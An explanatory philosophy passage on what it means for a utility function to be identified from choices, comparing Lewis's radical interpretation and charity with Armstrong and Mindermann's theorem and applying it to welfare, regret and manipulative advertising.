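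A third view starts from interpretation. In his 1974 paper on radical interpretation, David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires, and under what constraints, rather than how we could discover them in practice. One constraint is that Karl's behaviour should mostly make sense given his beliefs and desires. Another, the *principle of charity*, is that Karl should mostly believe and want what we would in his place. Donald Davidson's version of charity requires the interpreter to treat a person as largely rational and largely right about the world.

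These principles exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's three pairs for different reasons. A customer who wants nothing, or who always does the opposite of what she wants, doesn't behave sensibly given her desires. Under the greedy pair she does, because she always gets exactly what she wants. To exclude that pair, an interpreter needs Lewis's further requirement that her desires resemble ours, since few people want tea from one menu and coffee from another for no further reason. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later thought that he had been wrong to consider Karl in isolation from others of his kind.

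Charity has a different status for Lewis than Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, though it resembles them. An observer's assumption about a planner may be false, whereas Lewis takes principles like charity to be part of what it *is* to have beliefs and desires. Several interpretations may still satisfy these principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that indeterminacy in this sense means that no single interpretation is uniquely correct.

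The word "identified" therefore means something different on each view:

| What utility is | When it is identified | What it means if two different utility functions fit all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of choices | When only one summary fits, up to changes that affect no choice | They are two ways of writing down the same pattern |
| A mental state | When the evidence singles out the state the agent is in | At least one is wrong, and people's reports or brain data might show which |
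| Part of the best interpretation | When all the facts about the agent, together with the principles of interpretation, leave only one | There may be no fact about which is right |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem isn't a problem for someone who treats utility as a summary of behaviour, because every pair of a utility function and a way of deciding that fits the choices summarises the same behaviour. But if utility is treated as a mental state, the theorem means that choices alone can't reveal it.

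### Why welfare needs more than a summary

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is a little odd, since what a customer wants is a fact about her, at least if wants are mental states. The comparison fits better when the observer plans to use the inferred reward to decide what would be good for her.

Suppose a customer orders coffee at four o'clock and regrets it at midnight. To say she would have been better off with another drink, an observer needs a standard that her choice could fail to meet, and a summary of her choices doesn't provide one. Thoma's concession about beliefs helps in some cases. If Sam thought the wasabi was avocado, we can say he didn't get what he chose. But the customer may have known exactly what she was ordering. Her choices show that she favours coffee in the afternoon and sleep at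 night, but not which of the two should count. Sen's criticism of consistency axioms suggests we have to look outside the choices for an answer.

Treating preference as a mental state allows for mistakes, but it doesn't make preferences a measure of welfare. If a preference reflects everything the agent considers relevant, it reflects her moral reasons too. Someone who gives $90 of her $100 to charity may prefer to do so without being better off. An economist who uses an agent's utility function to measure the agent's welfare also needs an argument that getting what she prefers is good for her.

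The difficulty is greatest when someone else can influence the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulative advertising. Suppose a customer who has always ordered the plain coffee starts ordering the fine one after an advertising campaign. The campaign may have changed what she wants, in which case she now chooses well by her new standard. Or she may want the same thing as before, and the campaign has made her choose badly. Both descriptions fit all her orders, so the sales figures can't show whether the campaign did her any good.
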